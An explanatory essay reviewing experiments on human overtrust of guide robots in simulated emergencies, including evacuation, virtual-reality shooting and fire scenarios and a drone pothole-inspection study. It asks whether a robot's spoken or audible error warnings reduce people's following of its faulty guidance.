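# Spoken and audible error warnings from robots: do they stop people following faulty guidance?

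## What an error warning is meant to change

An error warning is a message or signal, from a robot or about it, that the robot's current guidance may be wrong. Guidance means any directions or advice that a person can follow or ignore. Suppose a guide robot is leading a visitor out of an office building during a fire alarm. At a junction, it points left down a corridor that ends in a storeroom, but the exit is on the right. As it points, a loudspeaker plays "I may be mistaken." This is an audible warning, which is any error warning that people hear, including a tone. The designers hope the visitor will stop, look around and find the exit sign.

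There is some reason to want a safeguard against faulty robot guidance. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated fire, although half of them had watched it navigate badly minutes before. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists blind following among the technical risks of evacuation robots and takes it, along with legal and ethical problems, as a reason for robots to keep out of the crowd's way instead of guiding it. An error warning is a less drastic remedy because the robot keeps guiding people and gives them a hint about when to ignore it.

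### Complying, relying and trusting

Compliance means doing what the robot directs or advises, whatever the reason. A visitor who turns left at a junction as directed is complying, whether from confidence in the robot, good manners or panic. Reliance means using the robot's output in place of one's own judgement or effort. A visitor who stopped reading exit signs when the robot arrived was relying on it well before the junction. Trust is a person's belief that the robot will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.

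In *Trust in automation*, a review whose definitions robot researchers still use, Lee and See distinguish trust, which they class as an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes people's intention to rely on the machine, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence can also change how much people rely on a machine without changing how much they trust it.

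A warning that only lowers people's reported trust in a robot could still leave them following its faulty guidance, because people sometimes follow robots they distrust. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a faulty robot made odd requests, some of which meant damaging property or leaking information. Participants found the robot less reliable and less trustworthy because of its erratic behaviour, but they were just as willing to do what it asked and carried out most of the requests. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot gave a time that contradicted the participant's own memory. Of those who attributed the discrepancy to the robot, 45.71% still went with the robot's time, compared with 87.30% of those who blamed human error. Blaming the robot may well have made people less likely to follow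 it, but participants chose their own explanations, and whatever led someone to blame the robot could also have affected their choice.

"Compliance" and "reliance" have a second meaning in the literature on alarms. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, uses them for two kinds of response to a warning system. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that compliance is acting when the warning comes, and reliance is taking no action while the system stays silent. This usage is confusing in the corridor, where complying with the warning means not complying with the robot's guidance. It is clearer to say that people heed a warning and comply with guidance. Boos and colleagues also count people as compliant only if they perceived and understood the robot's cue. A broader sense without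 that requirement suits evacuation experiments better, because a camera records where people walk but not why.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a robot and the robot's reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that reliability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, showed how easily overtrust can build up. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a feeding robot looked after their cat at home. Each day, participants could go on safari or make a dull drive to check on the feeding. The robot worked perfectly into the fourth week, and participants quickly came to trust it and checked less often. Then the robot failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant had spent those days on safari.

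Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that using a system is only a proxy for trusting it, and the same is true of following a robot. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, define overtrust as underestimating the harm that could result from a robot's recommendation, or the chance that the recommendation is faulty. But they measure it by how far people follow a robot through a virtual building during a simulated shooting, which is strictly a measure of compliance. The robot does tell participants beforehand that they may roam freely and leave by any visible exit, so they shouldn't follow it merely because they think the simulation requires it.

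A robot that finds its way at nine junctions out of ten deserves a good deal of trust on average, but none at the one where it is wrong. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for trust that follows such changes. An error warning is meant to produce this kind of trust by changing a visitor's decision at the moment of the error, without lowering their opinion of robots in general.

### Who warns, in what form, and when

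The warning in the corridor comes from the robot, but it could also come from a bystander who calls out that the robot is broken, or from a written notice on its casing. The source matters because people judge a warning partly by who or what gives it, as Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) note in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, their review of product and workplace warnings. When a manufacturer puts a warning on a bottle of solvent, the source is separate from the hazard, whereas a robot that warns about itself is both. The visitor has to believe the robot about its own unreliability while doubting it about the route. People can do this with a friend who admits to being lost.

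A warning can be speech, a tone, a gesture or text. Sound reaches people whichever way they are looking, and Wogalter and colleagues recommend it for short, simple messages where there is already too much to see. They also note that people have to learn what a tone means, whereas a spoken warning uses language they already know. Movement can also carry a message. In an example from Boos and colleagues, people understand more quickly that a robot is giving way at a narrow passage if it backs up a little than if it simply stops. A pointing arm that wavers might work as an error warning in the same way.

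A warning can also come at different times: before the task, at the moment of decision, or after an error, when it applies to the robot's next instructions. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust to a system's abilities. They separate measures that act before or after use from those that act during it. Most measures that act before or after use are static, so every user gets the same information. An adaptive measure first assesses whether each user is relying on the system too much or too little.

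People may follow a wrong direction even when they have been warned early. In the two studies reported in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a digital assistant gave directions, and participants knew from the start that a wrong suggestion would always be the opposite of the correct one. Anyone who spotted a bad "left" therefore knew to go right. According to the paper, people might recognise the bad suggestion and still turn left, because they had expected to go that way and hoped it would work out this time.

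### From the signal to the act

Research on product and workplace warnings offers a way to locate such failures. Wogalter and colleagues use the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver attends to the message, understands it, reconciles it with existing beliefs and attitudes, becomes motivated to act, and acts. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) used the same stages to organise the evidence on workplace warnings, and a post at Communications of the ACM describes applying them to computer security warnings, the dialog boxes that people often dismiss without reading.

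For a robot's error warning the sequence boils down to four steps. The person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, and have something to do about it. If each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply:

P(heeds) = P(notices) × P(understands, having noticed) × P(believes, having understood) × P(acts, having believed)

If people have a 90% chance of completing each of the four steps, only about 66% will complete them all. Improving the loudspeaker helps only with the first step.

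Whether people notice a warning depends on its salience (how strongly it stands out from everything else they see and hear) and its placement. Warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were using. People become less likely to notice a warning the more often they encounter it.

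Standards bodies treat understanding a warning as a separate requirement. The American standard for safety symbols requires that 85% of the general population understand a symbol's meaning, and the international standard requires 67%. No such standard covers a falling tone from a robot, which a visitor could mistake for a low-battery alert.

Even when nearly everyone notices and understands a robot's cue, many people may not act on it. Boos and colleagues illustrate this by combining data from two experiments on a robot that tries to go first through a narrow passage. In one, 97% of people perceived the robot's cue, and all of those understood it. In the other, 24% were willing to let the robot go first when its task was about as urgent as their own, and 73% when its task was slightly more urgent. The combination is only illustrative, because the two experiments involved different people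 and the cue was a request rather than an admission of error.

Belief and motivation come next. Familiarity weakens warnings at this stage too, because people who know a product well tend to see less hazard in it, and the same is probably true of a visitor whom the robot has led correctly through six corridors. Spoken warnings have a decent record of getting people to act. In *Behavioural compliance to voice and print warnings*, Wogalter and Young had participants measure and mix disguised chemicals from printed instructions, and more of them heeded a warning given both in print and by voice than one given only in print. Because the voice was added to the print, the comparison doesn't measure how well a voice warning works by itself.

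A person at a laboratory bench can also usually do what a warning asks. According to Wogalter and colleagues, a complete product warning has a signal word such as DANGER, a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and a directive such as "wear this type of mask". A robot that says "I may be mistaken" describes the hazard vaguely and leaves out the other three parts. The directive is hard to supply, because a robot with good information about the right exit could simply point to it. The visitor therefore has to find another way out alone, which may be impossible if smoke hides the signs.

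A warning can work without completing every step in the sequence. A familiar warning can remind people of a hazard without getting their conscious attention, and people step around obstacles they can't later recall. So a person may have slowed down because of a warning they don't remember. The four steps are still a good list of the places where a warning can fail.

### The choice at the junction

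Whether a believed warning changes the outcome depends on what else the person has to go on. A simple rule captures this. Let *r* be the visitor's estimate of the chance that the robot is right, and *s* the visitor's estimate of the chance of being right alone. The visitor follows the robot when

*r* > *s*

and otherwise ignores it. An error warning lowers *r*. If *r* falls and still ends up above *s*, the visitor has heard the warning, believed it, revised an opinion and turned left. Following a robot that has just announced its own doubts is then no lapse of reason; a stranger to the building may have nothing better. It also follows that a warning isn't the only lever. A lit exit sign or a map on the wall raises *s*, and that can tip the same decision without a word from the robot.

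The rule is a simplification because it treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores effort and politeness. Wischnewski and colleagues caution that people may rely on automation just to reduce their workload, and Boos and colleagues cite a proposal that willingness to comply depends on how polite the robot seems and how bad the consequences of refusing would be. Such motives can lead people to keep following a robot even when *s* is the larger number.

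### Both kinds of guidance count

A robot that constantly told people to ignore it might stop them following faulty guidance, but they would also lose whatever help it could have given them in a real fire. Lee and See call this disuse, and give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and went without their benefits.

A good error warning makes people less likely to follow a robot's wrong guidance but no less likely to follow its correct guidance. Testing a warning system therefore requires measuring how often people follow each kind of guidance, with and without the system. Suppose that without warnings, 90% of people follow the robot whether it is right or wrong. With one warning system, 40% follow it when it is wrong and 88% when it is right. With another, 40% follow it in both cases. The two systems would look equally good in a study that measured only responses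 to wrong guidance, even though the second makes people less likely to follow the robot whether it is right or wrong.

Few studies measure behaviour against a standard of this kind. Of the 96 publications in their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 that used a behavioural measure of reliance. For this measure, researchers work out the ideal amount of reliance and count departures from it in either direction. In one study, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate images to an automated aid. In the survey's example, delegating 18 images would be too many and 10 too few. The most common method was to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one, which does not show whether they still trusted the unreliable one too much. None of the studies took place in the field.

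The second rate is hard to measure in evacuation experiments. An emergency is convincing only about once per participant, and experimenters who want to see overtrust naturally use that one trial on a robot that is wrong.

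## An office evacuation with a robot said to be broken

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged something like the corridor scene in a real building. They recruited people on campus, paid them $10 each, and asked them to follow a robot to a meeting room, read an article and fill in a survey. The participants did not know that the study involved anything else.

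The robot had "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT" on its body in bright red letters. A hidden experimenter drove it, though it seemed to find its own way. For 13 participants, it went straight to the meeting room. For the other 13, it first went into a different room and drove in circles there.

While the participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The participant opened the door and found the robot in the smoke. It was now lit with red LEDs, and its white arms pointed towards a back exit the participant had never used. The door the participant had come in through was in another direction and had exit signs on it.

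All 26 participants followed the robot away from the door they had entered by. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that most participants recognised the robot's early mistake but still followed the robot. Robinette told GTRI, the university's research institute, that the team had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved untrustworthy. Another reason to expect this was that people evacuating a building tend to leave through the door they entered by, as Wagner points out in his lecture slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*.

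It is less clear that they were wrong to go. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and Gizmodo reasonably noted that people may have assumed it was steering them away from the fire. Someone who opens a door onto smoke doesn't know where the fire is, and the familiar way out may be dangerous. In the earlier rule, smoke lowers *s*, the visitor's estimate of the chance of being right alone. The main study therefore shows that one bout of bad guidance didn't put people off the robot, but not that they followed directions they could see were bad.

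### Sixteen more people

After everyone followed the robot, the researchers tried worse failures on small groups. Wagner's slides list a broken robot, an immobilised robot (five people) and a robot that gave incorrect guidance in the emergency (six people). Subtracting all the other groups from the experiment's 42 participants leaves five for the broken robot.

The robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out and a doorway partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two people squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood with the robot until the researchers collected them, and two left by the marked exit. The paper's abstract reports that most people in this situation didn't leave safely the way they had come in. That was true of four of the six, but only two of those four went where the robot pointed. The other two neither followed its directions nor stopped relying on it,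 and in a real fire waiting could have been just as deadly.

The counts for the other two groups have to be worked out from the totals. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the main study and the dark-room group leaves ten people who met a broken or immobilised robot. Nine of them followed it and one took the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues count 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail as following it or standing by it, one more than Robinette's totals imply. On their count, all ten followed. Either way, at least four of the five people with the broken robot followed it.

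Robinette's totals also show that the dark room made a difference, since two of the three people who used the marked exit were in that group of six. The counts fit R&D World's report that participants began to question the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency itself. They also fit a simpler explanation, that a dark room behind a couch is a much less believable exit than a door at the back of the building.

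### "Broken again"

In the broken-robot condition, the robot failed on the way to the meeting room. An experimenter gave a spoken error warning, apologising and saying that the robot was broken again, and told the participant how to walk the rest of the way. A few minutes later, the smoke appeared and the alarm sounded. At least four of the five participants in this condition followed the robot despite the warning.

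No one told the 26 people in the main study that the robot might be faulty. The people who did hear an announcement learned that the robot had broken down, which is a weaker warning than being told that its directions in a fire might be wrong. Computerworld's claim that people followed the robot "even though they'd been told it might be faulty" is therefore too broad.

The announcement should have been stronger than a robot's own warning in one respect, because it came from a person who plainly knew the robot, and participants didn't have to rely on a machine to report its own faults. But the experimenter was also in charge. If the staff know that a robot keeps breaking down, and it then turns up at the door with its lights on, a visitor may well assume they have fixed it. The word "again" might even have encouraged that assumption by making breakdowns sound routine. None of this applies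 neatly to a robot that announces its own faults. Its voice might be less credible than the experimenter's, or harder to ignore because it comes from the thing people are looking at. We can't tell which from five people who heard the warning from an experimenter.

The announcement also came too early to warn participants about the exit. Between hearing it and choosing a way out, they walked to the room, shut the door, read an article and started a survey. They then saw the robot they had been told was broken lit up and pointing. A participant could have noticed, understood and believed the announcement, and still have concluded that it no longer applied. Lee and See's temporal specificity would weaken the warning here, because trust that follows a robot's changing condition should recover when the robot seems to. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015)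 describes an earlier finding from the same laboratory that a robot's apology or promise worked better at the moment of decision than straight after the mistake.

The researchers had no comparison group that saw the robot break down in the same way but heard only the directions to the room, so they could not separate the effect of the announcement from that of the breakdown. The 26 people in the main study are a poor substitute because they neither heard the announcement nor saw a breakdown. The researchers also added the condition after the main study, so they did not randomly assign people to hear the announcement.

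The result still has some value. Everyone followed the robot in the main study, so a warning had plenty of room to lower the number, and an announcement that stopped nearly everybody would probably have shown an effect even among five people. A weaker effect could easily have been missed. Even if the announcement were a very good warning that stopped half of all the people who heard it, four or more people would still follow the robot in about 19% of groups of five, by chance alone.

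Robinette told R&D World he had concluded that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted". In the experiment, a person told participants that the robot was broken, and they followed it anyway. The experiment did not test a warning from the robot itself about an error it was making at the time.

### What the participants said

Afterwards, most participants said they had followed the robot because they thought it knew more than they did, or because they thought nobody would program a robot to lead people astray. Those are beliefs about the robot's purpose and its makers, and seeing it guide someone badly to a meeting room does little to change them. The researchers found this worrying. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes them as writing that people seem willing to believe in a robot's stated purpose even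 after watching it fail.

When asked about trust, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that participants inferred this trust afterwards from the fact that they had followed the robot. If so, the questionnaire adds little to what the researchers had already observed. But it also recorded a change of mind in the dark-room group, where all six participants said they wouldn't trust the robot again.

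Many participants had been looking at the robot and hadn't noticed the exit sign. This matters for warnings, because a person who has seen only one way out has no alternative to compare with the robot's guidance. Wagner and colleagues doubt whether "trust" is the right word for what happened, since their definition requires a person who trusts to know that there is an alternative.

Not everyone was frightened. Some participants attributed the danger to the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel at immediate risk. Wagner's slides report low scores for realism and a noticeable change in how confused people said they were. Some of the compliance may therefore have been ordinary cooperation with a study, in which participants go where the researchers' robot points.

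### The same failures on a screen

The result surprised the team because, in its earlier online studies, many people had stopped using a robot after a single failure.

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online workers find their way out of a maze-like virtual building. Each person first chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led the way to a corner with no exit and stopped. Participants were then given a second maze and chose again whether to use the robot.

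In one version, a quick escape earned a bonus that started at $1 and shrank to nothing as time passed. In the other, participants had to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they got out in time. Participants were warier of the robot in the emergency version from the start, with 69.8% choosing it for the first maze, compared with 84.9% in the bonus version.

Among people who used the robot and saw it fail, self-reported trust fell by 53% in both versions. About half of them refused the robot the second time in the emergency version, compared with only 30% in the bonus version. In the bonus version, 17% of the people with a good robot also went without it in the second maze, so the failure made no statistically significant difference to use. Many people used a robot that they said they didn't trust. Some explained that poor help was better than none, others expected the robot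 to do better this time, and quite a few were curious. The first explanation matches the rule at the junction, since *r* had dropped but was still above *s*.

The researchers also kept only failures that people could recognise. In pilot tests, one robot searched the whole maze except the place where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall near the exit, but participants didn't understand that it had failed. The drop in use therefore measures how people respond once they know that a robot has failed, but not how long they take to find out.

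The virtual office experiment in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* is the closest match to the physical one. The robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or by way of another room, and then they read that a fire alarm had gone off. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, although a marked one about as far away was in plain view. After a direct trip, 71% of participants followed the robot, compared with 24% after a detour.

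| Setting | Used or followed the robot after good guidance | After poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze, cash bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Virtual maze, emergency | 97% | about 50% |
| Virtual office, emergency | 71% | 24% |
| Real building, smoke and alarm | 100% (13 of 13) | 100% (13 of 13) |

The maze figures cover only people who had used the robot in the first maze. The office figures are the more informative comparison, and the gap between 24% and 13 out of 13 is too large to be explained by the small number of people in the real building.

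One of the researchers' explanations, reported by GTRI, is that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Another is that stress narrows attention. Wagner and colleagues cite research in which people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, and they suggest that participants may have fixed on the most obvious route, the one the robot was pointing to. That would explain why the exit sign went unnoticed. It fits less well with the participants who said they never felt in danger, and with Wagner and colleagues' report that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

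The opposite explanation, that people followed the robot because they weren't afraid enough, can't by itself account for the difference between the office and virtual evacuations. Ethics rules forbid putting participants in real danger, so anyone in the office who realized the smoke was fake risked little by following the robot. But people facing a virtual fire at home risked even less, and they abandoned the robot.

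The robot's physical presence may be part of the reason. Wagner and colleagues mention an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the same instruction came over a video link. It is probably harder to turn away from a robot that is gesturing at you than to press a different arrow key.

The studies also differed in what participants were told about their options. In the mazes, participants were asked on screen whether they wanted the robot. In the virtual office, they read in the text announcing the fire that they could take any path and that their payment didn't depend on which one they took. People in the real building got no such message before they opened a door and saw smoke and a robot pointing. If being reminded of their choice affected what people did, the virtual results may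 not apply to people who, like those in the real building, get no reminder. A useful warning might then have to remind people that they have a choice as well as cast doubt on the robot.

Robinette and colleagues leave open which setting is closer to a real fire, because neither a screen nor a smoke machine reproduces an emergency convincingly. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, says that the earlier work left many factors unexplored and calls physical evacuation experiments "a daunting task". Researchers could learn more by reusing the same hallway, smoke and robot, and telling half the participants beforehand that, if anything happens, they may leave by any door they like.

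## Guide robots that speak about themselves in simulated emergencies

A direct test of a robot's own error warning would be simple to design. A robot would lead people the wrong way in an emergency. Half of them would hear it announce, as it points, that it may be wrong, and the other half would get the same directions without the announcement. The warning's effect would be the difference in how many people follow the robot in each group. We have not found an experiment of this kind, though one may exist. In the two closest lines of research, a robot either admits to mistakes some minutes before an emergency or gives people reasons to follow it during one.

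### A crisis in virtual reality

After the experiments with smoke in a real hallway, Wagner built a virtual hallway with Holbrook and others. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* explains that they did this because people show a fight-or-flight response only if they think they may be in danger, and a fake emergency convincing enough to trigger that response could hurt somebody who panics.

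In the sessions Holbrook and colleagues describe, participants first meet a physical robot in a laboratory. Some meet a humanoid and others a machine that looks less like a person. The robot explains that they are there to give feedback on possible new campus buildings. It also says that its software is separate from the program that randomly chooses which buildings they visit and what happens there. This removes one sensible reason for following the robot later, which is that it might already know what will happen in the simulation.

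Participants then put on a headset and see a copy of the same room, with the robot in the same place. They practise walking by sliding their feet in special shoes and take a virtual elevator to the first building.

Nothing bad happens there. The robot gives a short tour, then follows the participant for two minutes of free exploration. It tells participants that they may use any visible exit and asks them to pick one and lead the way out, so they practise choosing a door with the robot behind them.

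In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors during the tour. Holbrook and colleagues call this a period of "acknowledged confusion", but they don't report what the robot says. The robot eventually finds the right room, where the participant rates how likeable, intelligent and alive it seems. A few seconds later there are gunshots and screams. A gunman kills a bystander in full view, and a window shatters over the participant. The participant can hide behind a large whiteboard in the room.

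In the baseline group, the robot then says "There is an emergency, I will power down" and shuts off. In the other two groups, either the humanoid or the less human-looking robot asks the participant to follow it and gives a series of bad recommendations. It first has them hide when they could escape through nearby exits, then heads for a distant exit close to the shooter instead of the nearer ones that other people have just fled through. The researchers also designed a fire version, in which the robot leads people past clearly marked exits while bystanders collapse in the smoke.

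### How many people followed

The team published its results in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. 홍 (2026) reported in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article for the Korean news site Insight, that about 300 students took part in fire and shooting scenarios. When the robot told them to follow, 59% went with it past safe exits or hiding places, towards the flames or gunfire. The humanoid led 69% of people into danger, and the other robot led 49%. When the robot powered down, every participant escaped or hid.

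That last result makes this experiment more informative than the one in the smoke-filled office, because it shows how people do without the robot. Everyone without it found safety, so the 59% passed up a good alternative. In terms of the earlier rule, their actual chance of being right alone was close to 100%, whatever they believed it to be.

The researchers also take the baseline result as evidence that participants weren't treating the crisis as a joke. That seems right, although a keen video game player would also run from a gunman without being afraid. The team has tried to make the danger feel more real. In the fire scenario, participants smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt hot air from a heater. Holbrook and colleagues were also working on a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury would cause real pain.

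The 59% is well below the 26 out of 26 in the real building. The robot's admissions and the practice at leaving by any door may each have contributed to the lower figure. But the two experiments also differed in the building, the robots, the kind of emergency and what the robot asked people to do, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

*How I AI*, UC Merced's interview with Holbrook, reports that over half the participants in one study from the same laboratory delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay. This is also compliance, but it is much less alarming than walking towards the gunfire. Staying hidden from a gunman can be sensible, and some people in the baseline group chose to hide without any advice.

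### Errors that every participant sees

Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports that people followed the robot "even after watching the machine lose its way and admit mistakes". This is accurate, but the experiment doesn't show that admitting mistakes does nothing to stop people following, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion.

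In the design that Holbrook and colleagues describe, every participant, including those in the baseline group, sees the robot make two errors and admit them. The groups differ in the robot's appearance and whether it offers guidance in the crisis, so comparing them can't show how the admission affected people's willingness to follow. If the robot had made the same wrong turns and said nothing, perhaps 80% of people would have followed it, which would mean the admission did a lot of good. Perhaps 59% would have followed anyway, which would mean it made no difference. The figure could even have been lower, because people may see a robot that admits its mistakes as honest.

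The missing comparison is with a robot that takes the same two wrong turns in silence. Adding a group with a faultless robot wouldn't show whether the errors or the admissions put people off, because it would remove both.

The timing is also wrong for an error warning, because the robot admits only to mistakes on the tour. By the time the shooting starts, it has found the room it was looking for. In Hong's account, it then says, with no sign of doubt, that this is an emergency and the participant should follow. Someone could believe everything the robot said about its wrong turns and still think it knows the emergency route, assuming that its makers had programmed that route more carefully than the tour. The announcement that the Georgia Tech robot was broken had the same weakness.

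The only statement about itself that the robot made to some groups and not others was that it would power down. Everyone who heard it reached safety, but the robot also stopped guiding them, which alone could explain the result. This still suggests that a robot could stop giving directions when there is good reason to doubt them, instead of warning people. People would then lose its help whenever the doubted directions were right.

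Changing one line of the robot's script would make this set-up a proper test of spoken warnings. When the gunfire starts, half the participants would hear "Follow me" and half would hear "Follow me, but I may be mistaken about the way out." Within each half, the robot would lead some people towards the shooter and others to a good exit, to check whether the warning also put people off good guidance. If each of the four groups had 100 people, and 59% of those without a warning followed the robot into danger, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 39% but would usually miss a drop to 50%.

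### Giving people a reason to follow

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) varied what a robot told people when they had to choose. In every message, the robot invited people to follow it and gave no warning.

The participants were online workers in the United States, who earned $3 for navigating a virtual office. A guide robot took them to a meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure of eight around some cubicles. The researchers meant the route to make the robot look incompetent, and 64% of people in pilot tests rated its performance as bad. In the meeting room, participants named their favourite colour, as an attention check, and said whether the robot had guided them well. Then an emergency announcement appeared on the screen and a timer began to count down. A crowd of animated people ran to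 the left, while the robot stood in the doorway and pointed right.

The experiment measured how willing people were to go against a crowd and follow a robot that had failed earlier. Both exits were the same distance away, so following the robot was not a mistake, and the experiment didn't measure how many people follow wrong directions.

All four versions of the robot's message began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three of them added a reason. About 60 people received each version. Nayyar and colleagues took their no-message group from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

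| Reason added to the invitation | Participants who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| None | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The robot's claim to know the closest exit drew twice as many people as the bare invitation, a statistically significant difference. With no message, 78% of people went with the crowd, but with this claim, nearly equal numbers followed the crowd and the robot.

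The researchers call "Because I am a robot" a placebic explanation, one that sounds like a reason but adds no relevant information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, in which empty reasons made people more likely to grant a request. Nayyar and colleagues report in their abstract that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow the robot, but the evidence for this is thin. About two more people followed the robot when it gave the empty reason than when it gave only the invitation, and the researchers acknowledge in their conclusion that neither message did significantly better than silence. The comparison with silence is also the weakest in the experiment, because any difference between the earlier and later groups of workers would look like an effect of the message.

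Nayyar and colleagues describe a robot that "displays" messages, so participants may have read them on a screen rather than heard them. The results may not carry over to a voice in a noisy corridor.

After the emergency, 47% of participants said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but recorded movements show that fewer than a third of those who received a message ended up in the corridor to the robot's exit. Some may have set off with the robot and changed their minds. A study that relied on the questionnaire would have overestimated compliance by about half.

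A second experiment, with a final sample of 116 people, compared a short message about the closest exit with a much longer one. In the long version, the robot said that it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the building's exits and could use its camera to find the closest one that wasn't blocked. About as many people followed the robot after the long message (39%) as after the short one (42%), but those who heard the long message took about seven and a half seconds longer to get out. Nayyar and colleagues give a p-value of 0.004 for this delay, but the test statistic they report corresponds to about 0.05, so the delay is less certain than it looks in the paper.

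### What if the robot explained its doubts?

These results give some reason to think warnings could work. People responded to the content of the message even though they couldn't check it and the claim was false, since neither exit was closer. If a robot can double the number of people who follow it by claiming knowledge it doesn't have, admitting ignorance might reduce that number.

The conditions were unusually good for that, though, because a person who doubted this robot could run after the crowd. An admission of ignorance might do much less in an empty corridor, where people would have less reason to trust the robot but no other guide to follow.

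A warning might also attract followers just because the robot is addressing them. The bare invitation drew 22% of people, compared with 12% for silence, though that gap may be due to chance. Suppose the gap is real and 17% would follow a robot that said "Would you like to follow me? I may be mistaken." The warning would then seem to have backfired compared with silence, but to have worked compared with the bare invitation. Researchers who test a spoken warning therefore need one group that hears an equally polite message with no doubt in it and another that hears nothing.

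Nayyar and colleagues also worry that a robot able to explain its behaviour may seem more like a person, and that people may then credit it with more ability than it has. An explanation of doubt could have the same effect. A robot that says "The smoke is blocking my camera, so I am guessing" gives people a good reason not to follow it, but it also appears to understand its situation, which a frightened person might find reassuring. The 20-point gap between the humanoid and the other robot in the virtual crisis makes this more plausible. According to 홍, the researchers think that stress strengthens people's urge to lean on others, and that this becomes dangerous when they see a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. In the interview with UC Merced, Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some settings, and voices are among the features that may increase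 the risk. A plain warning tone would avoid some of this but tell people much less.

More openness may not be enough. In *Who Should I Believe?*, the experiment in which a healthcare robot contradicted people's memories, participants overtrusted the robot whether it communicated with low or high transparency. One explanation the researchers suggest is that accepting a machine's answer takes less effort than questioning it. An evacuee with smoke in the hallway is even less able to weigh up what a robot says about its own limits.

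Wagner's current project could produce the missing experiment. Penn State's *CAREER* describes a $500,000 effort, funded by the National Science Foundation until the end of May 2027, to build evacuation robots that help people judge how far to trust them. The researchers plan to test whether a robot's commands and explanations improve that judgement. They also want robots to recognise when a person trusts them too much, which would let a robot warn only the people who need it. Finally, they aim to develop robots that can assert authority. This would help people who hesitate to follow correct guidance, but it would make a robot that is wrong more dangerous.

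## An inspection drone that warns with a falling tone or a written message

None of the evacuation experiments compared people who heard a robot's own error warning with people who didn't. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, made a similar comparison in a much calmer setting. Participants looked for potholes with a simulated drone. When the drone became unreliable, some saw a warning on the screen, some heard a falling tone and some got no warning.

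Participants steered the drone in a web browser along a route of 30 checkpoints, 10 of which had potholes. They had eight and a half minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints. At each one, they chose "Auto" or "Manual" in a pop-up window. If they chose Auto, they saw the drone's verdict for three seconds with a photograph of the road, and if they chose Manual, they saw the photograph and gave their own verdict. Nobody learned which verdicts were right. Choosing Auto is reliance rather than compliance, because the drone does the inspection but doesn't tell anyone what to do.

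According to the instructions, people inspecting by hand are right about 75% of the time, and the drone is very reliable but can vary with the weather. A gauge in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. For the first six checkpoints the weather was fine and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the screen darkened and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. The storm didn't make people any worse at inspecting by hand, and 86% of their own verdicts were right, so anyone who kept choosing Auto was now using the less accurate method.

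### How the system decided whom to warn

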